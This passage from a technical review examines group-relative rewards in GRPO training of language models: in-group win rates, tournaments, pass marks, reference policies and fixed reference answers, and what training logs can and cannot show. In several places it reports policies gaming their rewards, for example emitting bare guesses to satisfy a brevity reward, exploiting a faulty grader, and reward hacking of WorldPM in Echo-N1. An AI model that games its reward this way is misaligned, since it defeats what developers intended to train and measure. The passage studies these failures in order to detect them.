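| Policy loss | Says little about quality | Says little about quality |
| Mean reward | Follows quality as far as the scorer is accurate | Fixed at one half for win rates |
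| Spread of rewards | How much the scores differ | How consistent the verdicts are |
| Shares of all-right and all-wrong groups | Direction of change, with pass/fail rewards | No such groups |

At the start of each batch, the probability ratio ρ is 1 for every token, so GRPO's policy loss, which the optimizer minimizes, equals the negative of the mean advantage plus any KL penalty. The mean advantage is zero. Further steps on the same batch push the loss below zero as the policy moves toward the favored responses, whatever their quality.

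When the spread of scores given separately to each response narrows, the responses may have become uniformly good, uniformly bad or merely similar, so the spread is useful only alongside the mean. The spread of win rates carries less information. For eight responses, whatever their quality, the standard deviation of the win rates is always 0.33 if the judge's verdicts are consistent with a single ranking, and about 0.19 if the judge decides every pair by a coin toss.

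Using ranks as advantages doesn't by itself empty the log. GOPO takes its ranks from a reward model that scores each response separately, so Choi and colleagues could plot the mean raw reward, which rose faster than with GRPO. (Some of that speed may come from larger steps, since GOPO's advantages have a standard deviation of 1.31 in groups of eight, compared with 1 for GRPO.)

One of Yu's experiments shows how much an in-group reward can miss. A language model judge compared written descriptions of simulated moon landings, and training used only its verdicts. In the first pilot, all five policies crashed in every episode, but the judge still picked winners and losers among the crashes throughout. The descriptions had left out speed and leg contact, which made a near-landing look like a violent impact. With those details added, 27% of episodes ended in a landing, versus 92% when the comparisons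 used the true objective.

### Tournament-GRPO

*Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen et al., 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to research questions on the web and write long answers. The policy wrote eight reports per question, and a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, judged them against five to seven criteria that GPT-4o had written for that question before training. Depending on the tournament design, the judge compared reports in pairs and advanced one, or in groups of four and advanced two. After one to eight repeats with new groupings, the method rescaled each report's points so that the best of the eight got 1 and the worst got 0. It then added 1 for correct formatting, the only part of the reward with a fixed meaning, and applied GRPO's usual standardization.

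Rescaling keeps the average reward from being exactly one half, but that average still depends on how the points are distributed, not on how good the reports are. Yang and colleagues warn that the reward curve doesn't reliably indicate convergence, since the opponents change with every sample and every update. They use the curve only to check that the reward calculation is working, and measure progress on a separate test, Deep Research Bench, where the untrained model scored 32.13.

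| Training reward | After 600 steps | After 1,100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| One overall score per report | 38.60 | 32.14 |
| Scores on separate criteria | 42.79 | 41.20 |
| Criterion scores standardized separately (GDPO) | 40.61 | 50.71 |
| Win rates over all pairs | 46.25 | 50.57 |
| Pair tournaments, three repeats | 52.28 | 47.81 |
| Pair tournaments, four repeats | 46.33 | 55.04 |
| Tournaments in groups of four, eight repeats | 41.17 | 55.09 |

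The best tournament setting finished more than four points ahead of every other method, but it was the best of ten settings, while each other reward had one run. After 1,100 steps, the ten averaged 51.8, and four scored below both GDPO and plain win rates. Scores also rose and fell irregularly with the number of repeats, which suggests that results vary a good deal between runs. The case for tournaments is stronger on efficiency. Three repeats took 21 judge calls per question instead of 28 and cut training time from 89 to 68 hours.

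The same model judged outputs in both training and testing, so the policy could have raised its test score by learning that model's particular preferences. However, the paper reports that the method remained effective with other judges.

### Ranks combined with a correctness check

Ranking rewards can keep an absolute part. In RLRR (Reinforcement Learning with Relative Rewards), Niu and colleagues train a model that reads several responses together and puts them in order. For tasks without a checker, the reward runs evenly from 1 for the best response to 0 for the worst, which matches the win rates of a consistent judge. For tasks with a checker, the method adds a bonus for rank *r* to the pass/fail score *s*:

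$$R_i = s_i + \tau \tanh\!\left(\frac{r_{\max}}{r_i} - 1\right)$$

Correct responses always rank above incorrect ones. Among correct responses, clearly shorter ones rank higher, to offset the reward models' bias toward long answers, and the ranking model orders those of similar length.

With four responses and no ties, the bonuses average 0.52τ in every group. The mean raw reward is therefore the pass rate plus a constant, so tracking it during training still shows whether the policy passes more often. Standardization removes this information from the advantages, as usual. A group of four correct responses and a group of four incorrect ones both get advantages of 1.23, 0.63, −0.51 and −1.35, whatever the value of τ.

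Uniform groups now produce a gradient, which helps because Niu and colleagues found that the share of groups with mixed results fell below 40% late in ordinary training. They also cap the advantage of incorrect responses, to avoid rewarding failures too strongly, and limit the penalty on correct ones. With both limits at 0.1, the four failures would get 0.10, 0.10, −0.51 and −1.35, so an all-wrong group would no longer look like an all-correct one. On mathematics and logic problems, the version with the checker improved more than the version using ranks alone.

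### An opponent from the same group

*Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of comparisons by picking one response at random and comparing the rest of the group with it. A response that beats it gets an advantage of 1, and any other gets −1, with no standardization. If C is the opponent in the four-response example, A and B get 1 and D gets −1. If A is the opponent, the other three all get −1. The group's rewards average zero over the four possible opponents. The method drops groups whose verdicts are too lopsided, since comparisons with an unusually strong or weak opponent do little to distinguish the other responses. Jia and colleagues rejected using a response from an earlier round as the opponent because an improving policy would soon surpass it.

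They trained Qwen3-32B on Chinese creative writing and tracked its progress with a separate reward model that agreed well with human ratings. Training on comparisons raised the model's score on their own test from 1.23 to 3.84. A version trained with GRPO on ordinary reward-model scores reached only 2.83, and some of its text degenerated into gibberish. Its responses averaged 1,872 in length, including 417 of self-justifying explanation. Responses from the version trained on comparisons averaged 1,292, including 58 of such explanation.

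The comparison judge was less accurate than the ordinary reward model. It chose the preferred text in 57.5% and 54.8% of cases on two writing datasets, compared with 64.7% and 62.8% for the reward model. The experiment changed the judge, the reward and the advantage formula together, so we can't tell which change prevented the gibberish. Human raters also compared two models that had both started from a fine-tuned version. They preferred the one trained on comparisons in 28 cases and the one trained on scores in 18, and rated the two equal in 120. The difference between 28 and 18 could easily be chance.

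A follow-up, *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026), still compares responses with an opponent from the same group, but adds checks on single responses, such as word count, format, and correctness where an answer exists. Developers can log the results as a partial record of absolute quality.

### Why developers prefer comparisons

The main argument for comparisons is that separate scores bunch together as a policy improves. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a group with all its scores between 0.8 and 0.9. When they had a judge score the same responses repeatedly, its scores for a single response varied about as much as its scores across different responses. Standardization then turns much of this noise into advantages. A judge that sees two responses side by side can look for the difference directly.

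Yu tested this with two Gemini models on 6,792 pairs of landing descriptions, without training a policy. Scores from 0 to 10 ordered the pairs correctly 57% and 55% of the time, while ranking the whole group did so 64% and 66% of the time. About half of the pairs had tied scores. Comparisons had the largest advantage when the true difference was clear. They helped least when two landings were nearly equal and so deserved similar scores, because every method was then close to chance.

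Random errors on near-ties do little harm. Yu shows that such errors leave clear comparisons at almost full weight. A judge's bias toward whichever response comes first doesn't change the expected update if the order is random. In one landing task, getting about 25% of verdicts wrong hardly affected the result when the errors fell on near-ties or came from this kind of position bias. The same share of errors spread over all pairs reduced the final score from 262 to 70.

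### A consistent preference for style

A judge's preference for a feature of the text itself does not average out. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took responses that a judge had rejected and rewrote them to sound more assertive, wordy or flattering. This reversed the verdict in about 35% of pairwise comparisons but only 9% of comparisons based on separate scores. When two responses followed their instructions equally well, separate scores tied 85% to 93% of the time, while pairwise judges declared a tie only 2% to 7% of the time. The four judges were open models from 2024, so current models may do better.

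Scores often tie, which is a weakness when responses differ but useful when they don't. As training makes a group's responses more alike, a judge that rarely declares ties will more often pick a winner based on style.

A small bias is enough to change the policy completely. Suppose long and short answers are equally good, but the judge picks the long one 60% of the time. In the free-probability model, the share ℓ of long answers then grows at the rate

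$$\frac{d\ell}{dt} = 0.1\,\ell\,(1-\ell)$$

With a learning rate of 1 and no standardization, 44 natural-gradient steps raise the share of long answers from 10% to 90%, while the mean win rate stays at 0.5. If long answers were slightly worse, quality would fall throughout and the reward log would look the same.

If separate scores had the same bias toward length, their average would rise as answers got longer, and a developer could mistake that for progress. Logging response length would reveal the drift under either kind of reward, but a preference for flattery or false confidence is harder to track, especially if nobody suspects it.

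### Has anyone measured a decline?

*Tournament-GRPO* reports one run in which the score fell from 52.28 to 47.81 during training on in-group rewards, using pair tournaments with three repeats. But many other runs improved, and scores vary between settings by about as much as this one dropped.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) reports a larger decline in story writing. The experiments used online DPO (Direct Preference Optimization), which samples two responses from the current policy, has a judge pick the better one, and makes the winner more likely relative to the loser. Each pair is a group of two, so its mean win rate is always one half. A separate, fixed judge, called Gold, compared stories from different points in the run, and these comparisons gave each version of the policy an Elo rating. With a four-billion-parameter policy and a training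 judge of the same size that generated reasoning before its verdict, the rating peaked at 803 and had fallen to 501 by step 460. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means the earlier version would win about 85% of Gold's comparisons between the two.

Across eight pairings of policy and judge sizes, policies trained with reasoning judges ended an average of 130 points below their peak, and those trained with judges that answered directly ended 60 below. A noisy curve nearly always ends below its highest point, but noise probably doesn't explain a drop of 302 points. Gold itself is a bigger source of doubt. It is a language model trained on Reddit votes, and its ratings matched those votes on 79% of new story pairs. A high Gold rating also doesn't guarantee good writing, since in one highly rated run, 94% of the best version's stories opened with the same line.

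In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied a related reward that is higher for answers matching the group's majority. In one run with Qwen3-8B, the share of responses agreeing with the majority rose from 0.78 at the first update to 0.86 at the second. Accuracy on a separate set of competition problems fell from 29.5% after the first update to 9.0% after the second, when 96% of responses hit the length limit, mostly because they repeated endlessly. Agreement was measured on the responses used for each update, so the 0.86 describes the model just before its final collapse. In another run, agreement fell as the model deteriorated. Xu and colleagues conclude that developers can't use these statistics to decide when to stop training.

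None of the three studies had people rate a GRPO policy's responses throughout a training run that used in-group win rates as the reward. Given a biased judge, the arithmetic implies that human-rated quality can fall while the win-rate curve stays flat, but nobody has yet measured such a decline directly.

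## Fixed reference points outside the group

Win rates within a group average one half because the policy supplies both sides of every comparison. An anchor adds a reference point from outside the group, such as a pass mark, a record of past rewards, an earlier model or a stored response. Some anchors let developers see how good the responses are. Others only discourage the policy from changing, which protects quality only if the policy was good to begin with.

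### A pass mark

Garg and colleagues, who object that the group mean can reinforce failures, propose a small change to the baseline. Their method, CoRPO (Correctness-Relative Policy Optimization), uses the group mean only when it is above a fixed pass mark *c*:

$$A_i = R_i - \max(c,\, \mu)$$

While a group's mean is below the pass mark, every failed response gets a negative advantage. Once the mean rises above the pass mark, the rule is the same as centering on the group mean, so a response that passes can still get a negative advantage if it scores below the mean.

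They tested it by training Qwen3-8B to check solutions that Qwen3-8B had written, using groups of eight and no KL penalty. The model reads a question and two candidate solutions, and rates each solution −2, −1, 1 or 2. The reward depends on how much higher it rates the correct solution than the wrong one. A lead of three or four points earns 1, and a lead of one or two earns 0.5. A tie or a deficit of up to two points earns −1, a larger deficit earns −2, and the pass mark is 0.

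In one group with a mean reward of −1.125, a response that rated the correct solution −1 and the wrong one 1 earned a reward of −1. Subtracting the group mean gives this mistake an advantage of 0.125, whereas CoRPO gives it −1. In one early GRPO batch of 64 prompts with eight responses each, 18% of the responses were failures that likewise had a positive advantage.

A positive advantage for a failure doesn't by itself make the update point the wrong way, and the pass mark hardly changes where the update points on average. Without division by the standard deviation, the expected update on a prompt is

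$$\mathbb{E}[A_i\,g_i] = \mathbb{E}[f(R_i)\,g_i], \qquad f(r) = r - \mathbb{E}\Big[\max\Big(c,\ \tfrac{1}{G}\big(r + \textstyle\sum_{j \ne i} R_j\big)\Big)\Big]$$

The expectation inside *f* is over the other responses in the group. If *r* rises, the baseline rises by at most 1/G as much, so *f* rises too. In groups of eight, CoRPO preserves 87.5% to 100% of every difference between two rewards, while centering preserves 87.5%, so both rules favor the same responses.

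Any large benefit must then come from individual updates, in which lowering the probability of every sampled failure may keep the policy from converging too early. This fits the explanation of Garg and colleagues, who found that negative advantages dominated early training, when positive advantages contributed about 0.3 times as much to the loss. This ratio rose later, whereas with GRPO it stayed near 1.

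The next table shows pass@16 and the mean accuracy over the 16 attempts, both in percent.

| Trained on | Tested on | Pass@16, GRPO | Pass@16, CoRPO | Mean, GRPO | Mean, CoRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Coding | 87.8 | 87.2 | 67.1 | 65.5 |
| Coding | Mathematics | 88.8 | 90.1 | 60.2 | 61.7 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 89.3 | 88.4 | 63.0 | 61.5 |
| Mathematics | Coding | 83.4 | 83.9 | 47.0 | 47.2 |

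CoRPO did slightly worse than GRPO in the domain it trained on and slightly better in the other. The differences look larger when the results are split by type of pair. On pairs of two wrong solutions, pass@16 was 56.0% with CoRPO and 50.0% with GRPO. On pairs of two correct solutions, it was 95.8% with CoRPO and 89.6% with GRPO. On pairs from the training domain in which the first solution was correct, CoRPO did worse, with 83.2% compared to 87.1% for GRPO.

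These differences rest on very few cases. The test sets held 196, 98 and 157 pairs. The scores for pairs of two wrong solutions and pairs of two correct solutions are consistent with subsets of 50 and 48 pairs, which add up to the 98 in one test set. If that is the split, each gain is three pairs. The loss in the training domain is at most eight pairs. On pairs of two wrong solutions, a fixed pass mark that never switched to the group mean reached 64.0%, so the switch may not help there.

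Pass@16 is also a poor measure for this task. A model that rated both solutions at random would put the correct one ahead in six of the 16 possible combinations of ratings, so it would have a 99.9% chance of doing so at least once in 16 attempts. A high score may therefore reflect varied ratings more than good judgment. CoRPO also makes more conservative updates and progressed more slowly on hard problems in its training domain, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the pass mark from the effect of smaller updates.

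The better argument for a pass mark is that it adds information to the training log. The share of responses whose baseline was the group mean rose from about 30% to 80% during training. This share depends on how many groups reach a fixed point on the reward scale, so a later drop would indicate a decline. The fixed midpoint for pass/fail rewards gives similar information, because its average advantage follows the pass rate. But CoRPO's advantages don't show a decline that stays above the mark, since they still average zero if a group's mean falls from 0.9 to 0.1.

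### Past performance

Many rewards have no natural passing score, but developers can compare a response's reward with the policy's past rewards. P-GRPO, a method from Wang and colleagues, standardizes rewards within clusters of similar users. It stores a mean and standard deviation for each cluster, giving equal weight to all rewards since the start of training.

Such a record lags behind the policy. Suppose the average reward starts at r₀ and falls by *s* at every update. After *t* updates, the current average is r₀ − st, but the stored mean is r₀ − st/2. The average advantage is then

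$$\frac{(r_0 - st) - (r_0 - st/2)}{\sigma_c} = -\frac{st}{2\,\sigma_c}$$

where σ_c is the cluster's stored standard deviation. The average advantage turns negative and reflects half of the decline, whereas GRPO's would stay at zero.

The signal fades if the decline stops. Suppose the average reward is 0.85 for 1,000 updates, then drops to 0.25 and stays there. After 100 updates at the lower level, the stored mean is 0.80, so the typical response falls 0.55 short of it. After another 900, the stored mean is 0.55 and the shortfall is only 0.30. The policy has not improved. The shortfall shrank because poor rewards now make up half of the record. The running accuracy that *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* uses to scale advantages also drifts with the policy.

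The stored mean doesn't change the expected direction of the update, so history alone shouldn't improve training much. An experiment on film recommendations supports this. When Wang and colleagues assigned users to clusters at random, accuracy fell to GRPO's level, even though the method still standardized against the whole history.

In Wang and colleagues' comparison of several methods, GRPO reached 71.9% accuracy. Standardizing within each cluster using only the current batch gave 73.7%, and P-GRPO gave 75.7%. Only P-GRPO's gain over GRPO was statistically significant (p = 0.009). Wang and colleagues attribute its lead over the batch version to rare clusters contributing few responses to any one batch. On this account, data from earlier batches helps by enlarging the sample, and its age is a drawback.

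### A reward that the others can't outvote

Developers often add rewards for brevity, speed or format to a reward for correctness. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) show that this can ruin correctness even when each reward makes sense by itself. When they trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying under 200 tokens, the policy learned to output a bare guess.

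| Training reward | Pass@4 | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.076 | 497 |
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 |
| Correctness and brevity, equal weights | 0.220 | 9 |
| The same, without dividing by σ | 0.212 | 9 |
| Correctness and brevity, weights 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.213 | 9 |
| Brevity counts only if the answer is correct | 0.581 | 175 |

Lowering the weight on brevity didn't help, partly because of standardization. On a hard problem, often none of the eight responses is correct. If only one is short, it earns a reward of 0.1 and the others earn 0. Its advantage is 2.65, the same as with a weight of 0.5. But the run without division by σ collapsed too, so standardization can't be the whole explanation. A short guess is also easier to produce than a correct solution, and equal weights give both the same reward.

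The last row of the table shows the remedy, trust-anchored gating. With R_P for the trusted reward and R_A for the auxiliary one, both either 0 or 1, the combined reward is

$$R = R_P\,\frac{1 + \lambda R_A}{1 + \lambda}$$

With λ = 1, a wrong answer earns 0 regardless of length, a long correct answer earns 0.5, and a short correct answer earns 1. The policy kept most of its accuracy, and its responses were 44% shorter than with a reward for correctness alone.

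A second test simulated a faulty grader by rewarding negative final answers, although only about 5% of the problems had a negative correct answer. With equal weights, Qwen3-1.7B gave negative answers 99.9% of the time and its pass@4 fell to 0.026. With the gate, its pass@4 was 0.494, close to the 0.481 from training on correctness alone.

Li and colleagues also propose a way to choose the trusted reward. They train a copy of the model on each reward separately for 300 steps and pick the reward that moves the model least from its starting point. They reason that a reward with an easy exploit pulls the model toward behavior it almost never showed before. In their experiments, auxiliary rewards moved the model between 2.8 and 23 times as far as correctness did, so correctness was always the reward they picked.

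The rule is less safe than this record suggests. The auxiliary rewards were synthetic, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that a small movement doesn't guarantee agreement with what developers want. A format check that the starting model always passes would produce only zero-variance groups and no movement, so the rule would select it over correctness. A developer who already knows which reward matters most would do better to specify it than to use the rule.

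Gating makes the average reward more informative, but the advantages still don't reflect the absolute level of reward because GRPO standardizes the combined reward. With λ = 1, the average always lies between half the pass rate and the full pass rate, so it can't stay high if correctness collapses. It can still rise when correctness falls moderately. For example, if the pass rate drops from 60% with all answers long to 40% with all correct answers short, the average rises from 0.30 to 0.40.

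### An earlier model as the anchor

GRPO's original fixed reference point is the reference policy. For example, *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (2026) penalizes distance from the frozen starting model with a weight β of 0.04. Clipping uses a different model. As *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* points out, it compares the policy with the slightly older version that produced the current batch. Because that version keeps changing, clipping restrains each step but doesn't limit the total change over many steps, which a frozen reference policy does restrain.

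The KL penalty acts as if it subtracted

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

from the reward of each response. Nothing in this expression measures quality. With β = 0.04, a response that has become 148 times as probable as it was in the reference policy loses 0.2, whether it is a new insight or a new trick. If training ran to its optimum on one prompt with raw rewards, the policy would be

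$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

The KL penalty doesn't restore the reward level that centering removes, because adding a constant to every reward multiplies all the terms by the same factor and changes nothing.

Under this formula, the limit can be loose. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.04, the probability of a response with full reward can grow by a factor of e²⁵, about 70 billion, relative to one with no reward. At that strength, the penalty mostly affects how far the policy has moved when developers stop training, and has little effect on where it would end up if training continued.

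A KL penalty protects qualities that the reward doesn't measure if the starting model already had them. This is why it preserved picture quality in Flow-GRPO when the reward measured only the objects in the picture. But it doesn't help correct faults that the starting model already had, and its effect can become negligible, as in the collapse into refusal.

Some recipes replace the reference policy with a newer one during training. If each stage runs to its optimum before the replacement, the policy after *n* stages is

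$$\pi_n(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\; e^{nR(y)/\beta}$$

Ten stages therefore have the same effect as one stage with a tenth of the penalty. Each replacement of the reference model resets the measured distance to zero, so a policy can move far from the starting model while the logged KL stays small. Dropping the penalty removes even this restraint, although developers can still measure the distance from the starting model.

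### Damage outside the sampled group

A frozen reference policy can also miss damage because the penalty covers only sampled responses. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) found a clear case in recommender systems in *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers*. They used a language model to generate the code of the product a shopper will choose next. For each shopper, GRPO sampled 16 products and rewarded the one the shopper had chosen. When that product was in the group, the other 15 received negative advantages.

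Shops often pass hundreds of a model's recommendations to another system for the final choice, so Chen and colleagues had the model rank the whole catalog before and after training. Hit@K is the share of test shoppers whose actual next product is among the model's top K. On a dataset of office products, hit@10 rose from 16.0% to 16.4%, but hit@500 fell from 52.8% to 47.7%, a decline that a developer checking only the first ten results would have missed.

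The 15 rejected products are mostly plausible choices, and many are what similar shoppers choose next. Because the network shares its parameters across shoppers, pushing a product down for one person also pushes it down for others, including people whose groups never contain it. When Chen and colleagues kept only the positive advantages, both the drop in hit@500 and the gain at the top disappeared. When they kept only the negative advantages, hit@500 fell by about 20 points.

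GRPO ran with a frozen reference policy and a β of 0.001. The KL penalty was estimated from the sampled products, so it didn't reflect declines among products that weren't sampled. Hit@500 fell by 5.1 points with the frozen reference and by 6.4 points with one that moved toward the current policy during training. After a second pass over the data, it had fallen by 8.9 points. The 6.4 and 8.9 figures come from runs with one random seed, whereas the 5.1 is an average over three.

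The remedy applies a penalty where the KL term has no samples. For each shopper, the method draws 16 products from outside the group, most of them similar to the sampled ones, and compares how the frozen model and the current policy divide probability among them. With *S* for this set,

$$q_\theta(i) = \frac{\pi_\theta(i \mid x)}{\sum_{j \in S} \pi_\theta(j \mid x)}, \qquad \text{added loss} = 0.1 \times \mathrm{KL}(q_0 \,\|\, q_\theta)$$

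where q₀ is the same quantity for the frozen model. This raised hit@500 on the office data back to 52.1% and kept the gain at the top.

The added term helped most where GRPO had reduced hit@500 most. Before reinforcement learning began, Chen and colleagues used the starting model's top candidates to estimate which products training would penalize most. For test shoppers whose next product was in the group predicted to be penalized most, hit@500 fell by 23.4 points under GRPO and by 3.1 with the added term. These figures come from one seed on the dataset with the largest overall loss. On a dataset of industrial products, the corresponding falls were 10.9 and 2.3 points. On three other datasets, GRPO had reduced overall hit@500 by less than 0.7 points.

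Within-group standardization is probably not the main cause. A related method that standardizes over the whole batch lost about 15 points on the office data, three times as much as GRPO.

The added term is itself ipsative because it divides each probability by the total for the 16 outside products. If all of them became a hundred times less probable, the term would still be zero. It preserves the starting model's order among those products, including any mistakes in that order. Chen and colleagues detected the absolute loss only because they tested every model on the same shoppers with the same full catalog.

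### Scoring against a response that never changes

Using a fixed response from outside the group is the simplest way to make comparisons meaningful over time. Suppose a judge compares each new response with the same stored answer to the prompt, and the chance of a win depends on the difference between their scores, as in the formula for reward models. Since the stored answer's score stays constant, a rising win rate means the judge rates the policy's responses higher than before. This average win rate can vary between 0 and 1, while the average win rate within the group is fixed.

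In *Writing-RL*, Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) used this kind of reward to train models for long-form writing. A response earns 1 for beating the reference, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. They always show the judge the reference first, because judges tend to favor whichever text comes first. A response as good as the reference therefore scores below 0.5 on average, but this bias stays the same throughout training, so win rates from different points in a run remain comparable.

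A single reference measures well only over a limited range. Under the reward-model formula, a response that scores the same as the reference has a 50% win rate, and one that scores three units higher has a 95% win rate. Another three units add less than five percentage points. Lei and colleagues saw problems at both ends of the range when they took a seven-billion-parameter model that scored 83.7 on WritingBench and trained it against fixed references of different quality.

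| Source of the references | Score after training |
|---|---|
| The model itself, before training | 86.8 |
| Qwen-Plus | 87.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.2 |
| The best available response to each prompt | 82.5 |

When the references were the model's own earlier responses, it soon won nearly every comparison and the reward stopped guiding it. With the strongest references, it rarely won early on and ended up worse than before training. Lei and colleagues attribute this decline to unstable learning from rare rewards. So a very high standard may be suitable for measuring progress but too hard to learn from.

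One approach is to start each prompt with an easy reference and move to a stronger one when the policy wins. This schedule gave an average of 84.5 across three writing tests, compared with 83.4 without it. But the policy will win less often against the stronger reference, so its win rate drops even though its writing hasn't got worse. To interpret the win rate, developers would have to log which reference each prompt has reached. Even that log wouldn't show a decline in the writing, because the schedule never returns to an easier reference after a loss.

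Several stored responses per prompt can cover a wider range of quality than one. *RankBuffer* (2026) starts with four for each query and ranks the policy's responses against them. The four range from weak to strong and come from either an existing dataset or the policy's first pass over the training queries. First-pass responses are useful because they show where the policy began, but they remain a fixed scale only until they are replaced.

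Other methods add an outside response or reward to the group itself. *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) adds the dataset's reference answer, which raises the group mean and penalizes trivial responses. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning for Anomalous Video Understanding* (2026) adds an imagined reward of 0, so groups with identical positive rewards still produce an update. If all the real responses earn the same reward, standardizing the enlarged group cancels out their distance from the added reward, as it did with the imagined perfect response.

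Comparing responses with a fixed answer doesn't stop the policy from exploiting the judge. *Echo-N1* (2025) trained a model for emotional conversation using two kinds of reward from the reward model WorldPM. Reward hacking began after about 3,000 samples when the reward was WorldPM's raw score, and after about 4,000 when it was the estimated probability of beating a fixed high-quality answer. If WorldPM derives that probability from the difference between two scores, the fixed answer only shifts all the scores for a prompt by the same amount. Converting the differences to probabilities then compresses the highest scores, which could explain the delay by reducing the reward for extreme scores. The win rate against the fixed answer stays comparable over time, but it eventually measures how well the policy has learned to get high scores from WorldPM.

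Developers can avoid part of this problem by using the fixed comparison only for evaluation. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026) trains on one kind of reward but evaluates on five outside benchmarks, including the win rate against a fixed baseline model on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests. One comparison run uses random rewards, which helps show whether a gain depends on what the reward measures.

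A separate test is especially useful when training compares responses only with one another. In the Open Rubric System, Jia and colleagues draw the opponent from the current group, so wins alone can't show progress, but scores on five fixed benchmarks can. The average score was 71.3, compared with 68.4 for training on an ordinary reward model, though the score on EQ-Bench, a test of emotional intelligence, was lower, at 81.2 compared with 82.2.

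### Which anchors reveal a decline

If all of a policy's responses became worse by the same amount and the evaluator's scores fell to match, GRPO's advantages would not change.

| Anchor | What would change | When it would miss the decline |
|---|---|---|
| Pass mark with group mean | More groups fall below the mark | Rewards stay above the mark |
| Stored past rewards | The average advantage turns negative | Low rewards have filled the record |
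| Trusted reward as a gate | The average reward falls | Gains on other rewards offset the loss |
| Reference policy | The distance may grow, as it would with an improvement | Always, since distance has no good or bad direction |
| Order of unsampled responses | Nothing, if all of them fall together | Whenever the order stays the same |
| Fixed outside response | The win rate falls | The policy already wins or loses almost every time |

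The fixed response and the pass mark restore information about absolute quality. The trusted reward does too, but only for what its criterion covers, and stored rewards do so only for a while. The reference policy and the term for unsampled responses only limit how much the policy changes. This can prevent damage, as the recommender results show, but a developer can't use either of them to measure quality.

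Fixed reference points mostly help the developer track absolute quality and have little effect on the update. A pass mark or a stored mean hardly changes the direction of the expected gradient, and GRPO standardizes win rates against a fixed response like any other reward. When a frozen evaluator scores each response separately, the average raw reward already shows absolute quality, so reference points add little to the log. They are most useful when the reward compares responses within the group, because the reward curve then doesn't show absolute quality. The developer can measure it by regularly comparing the policy's output with a fixed set of outside responses that isn't used in training.
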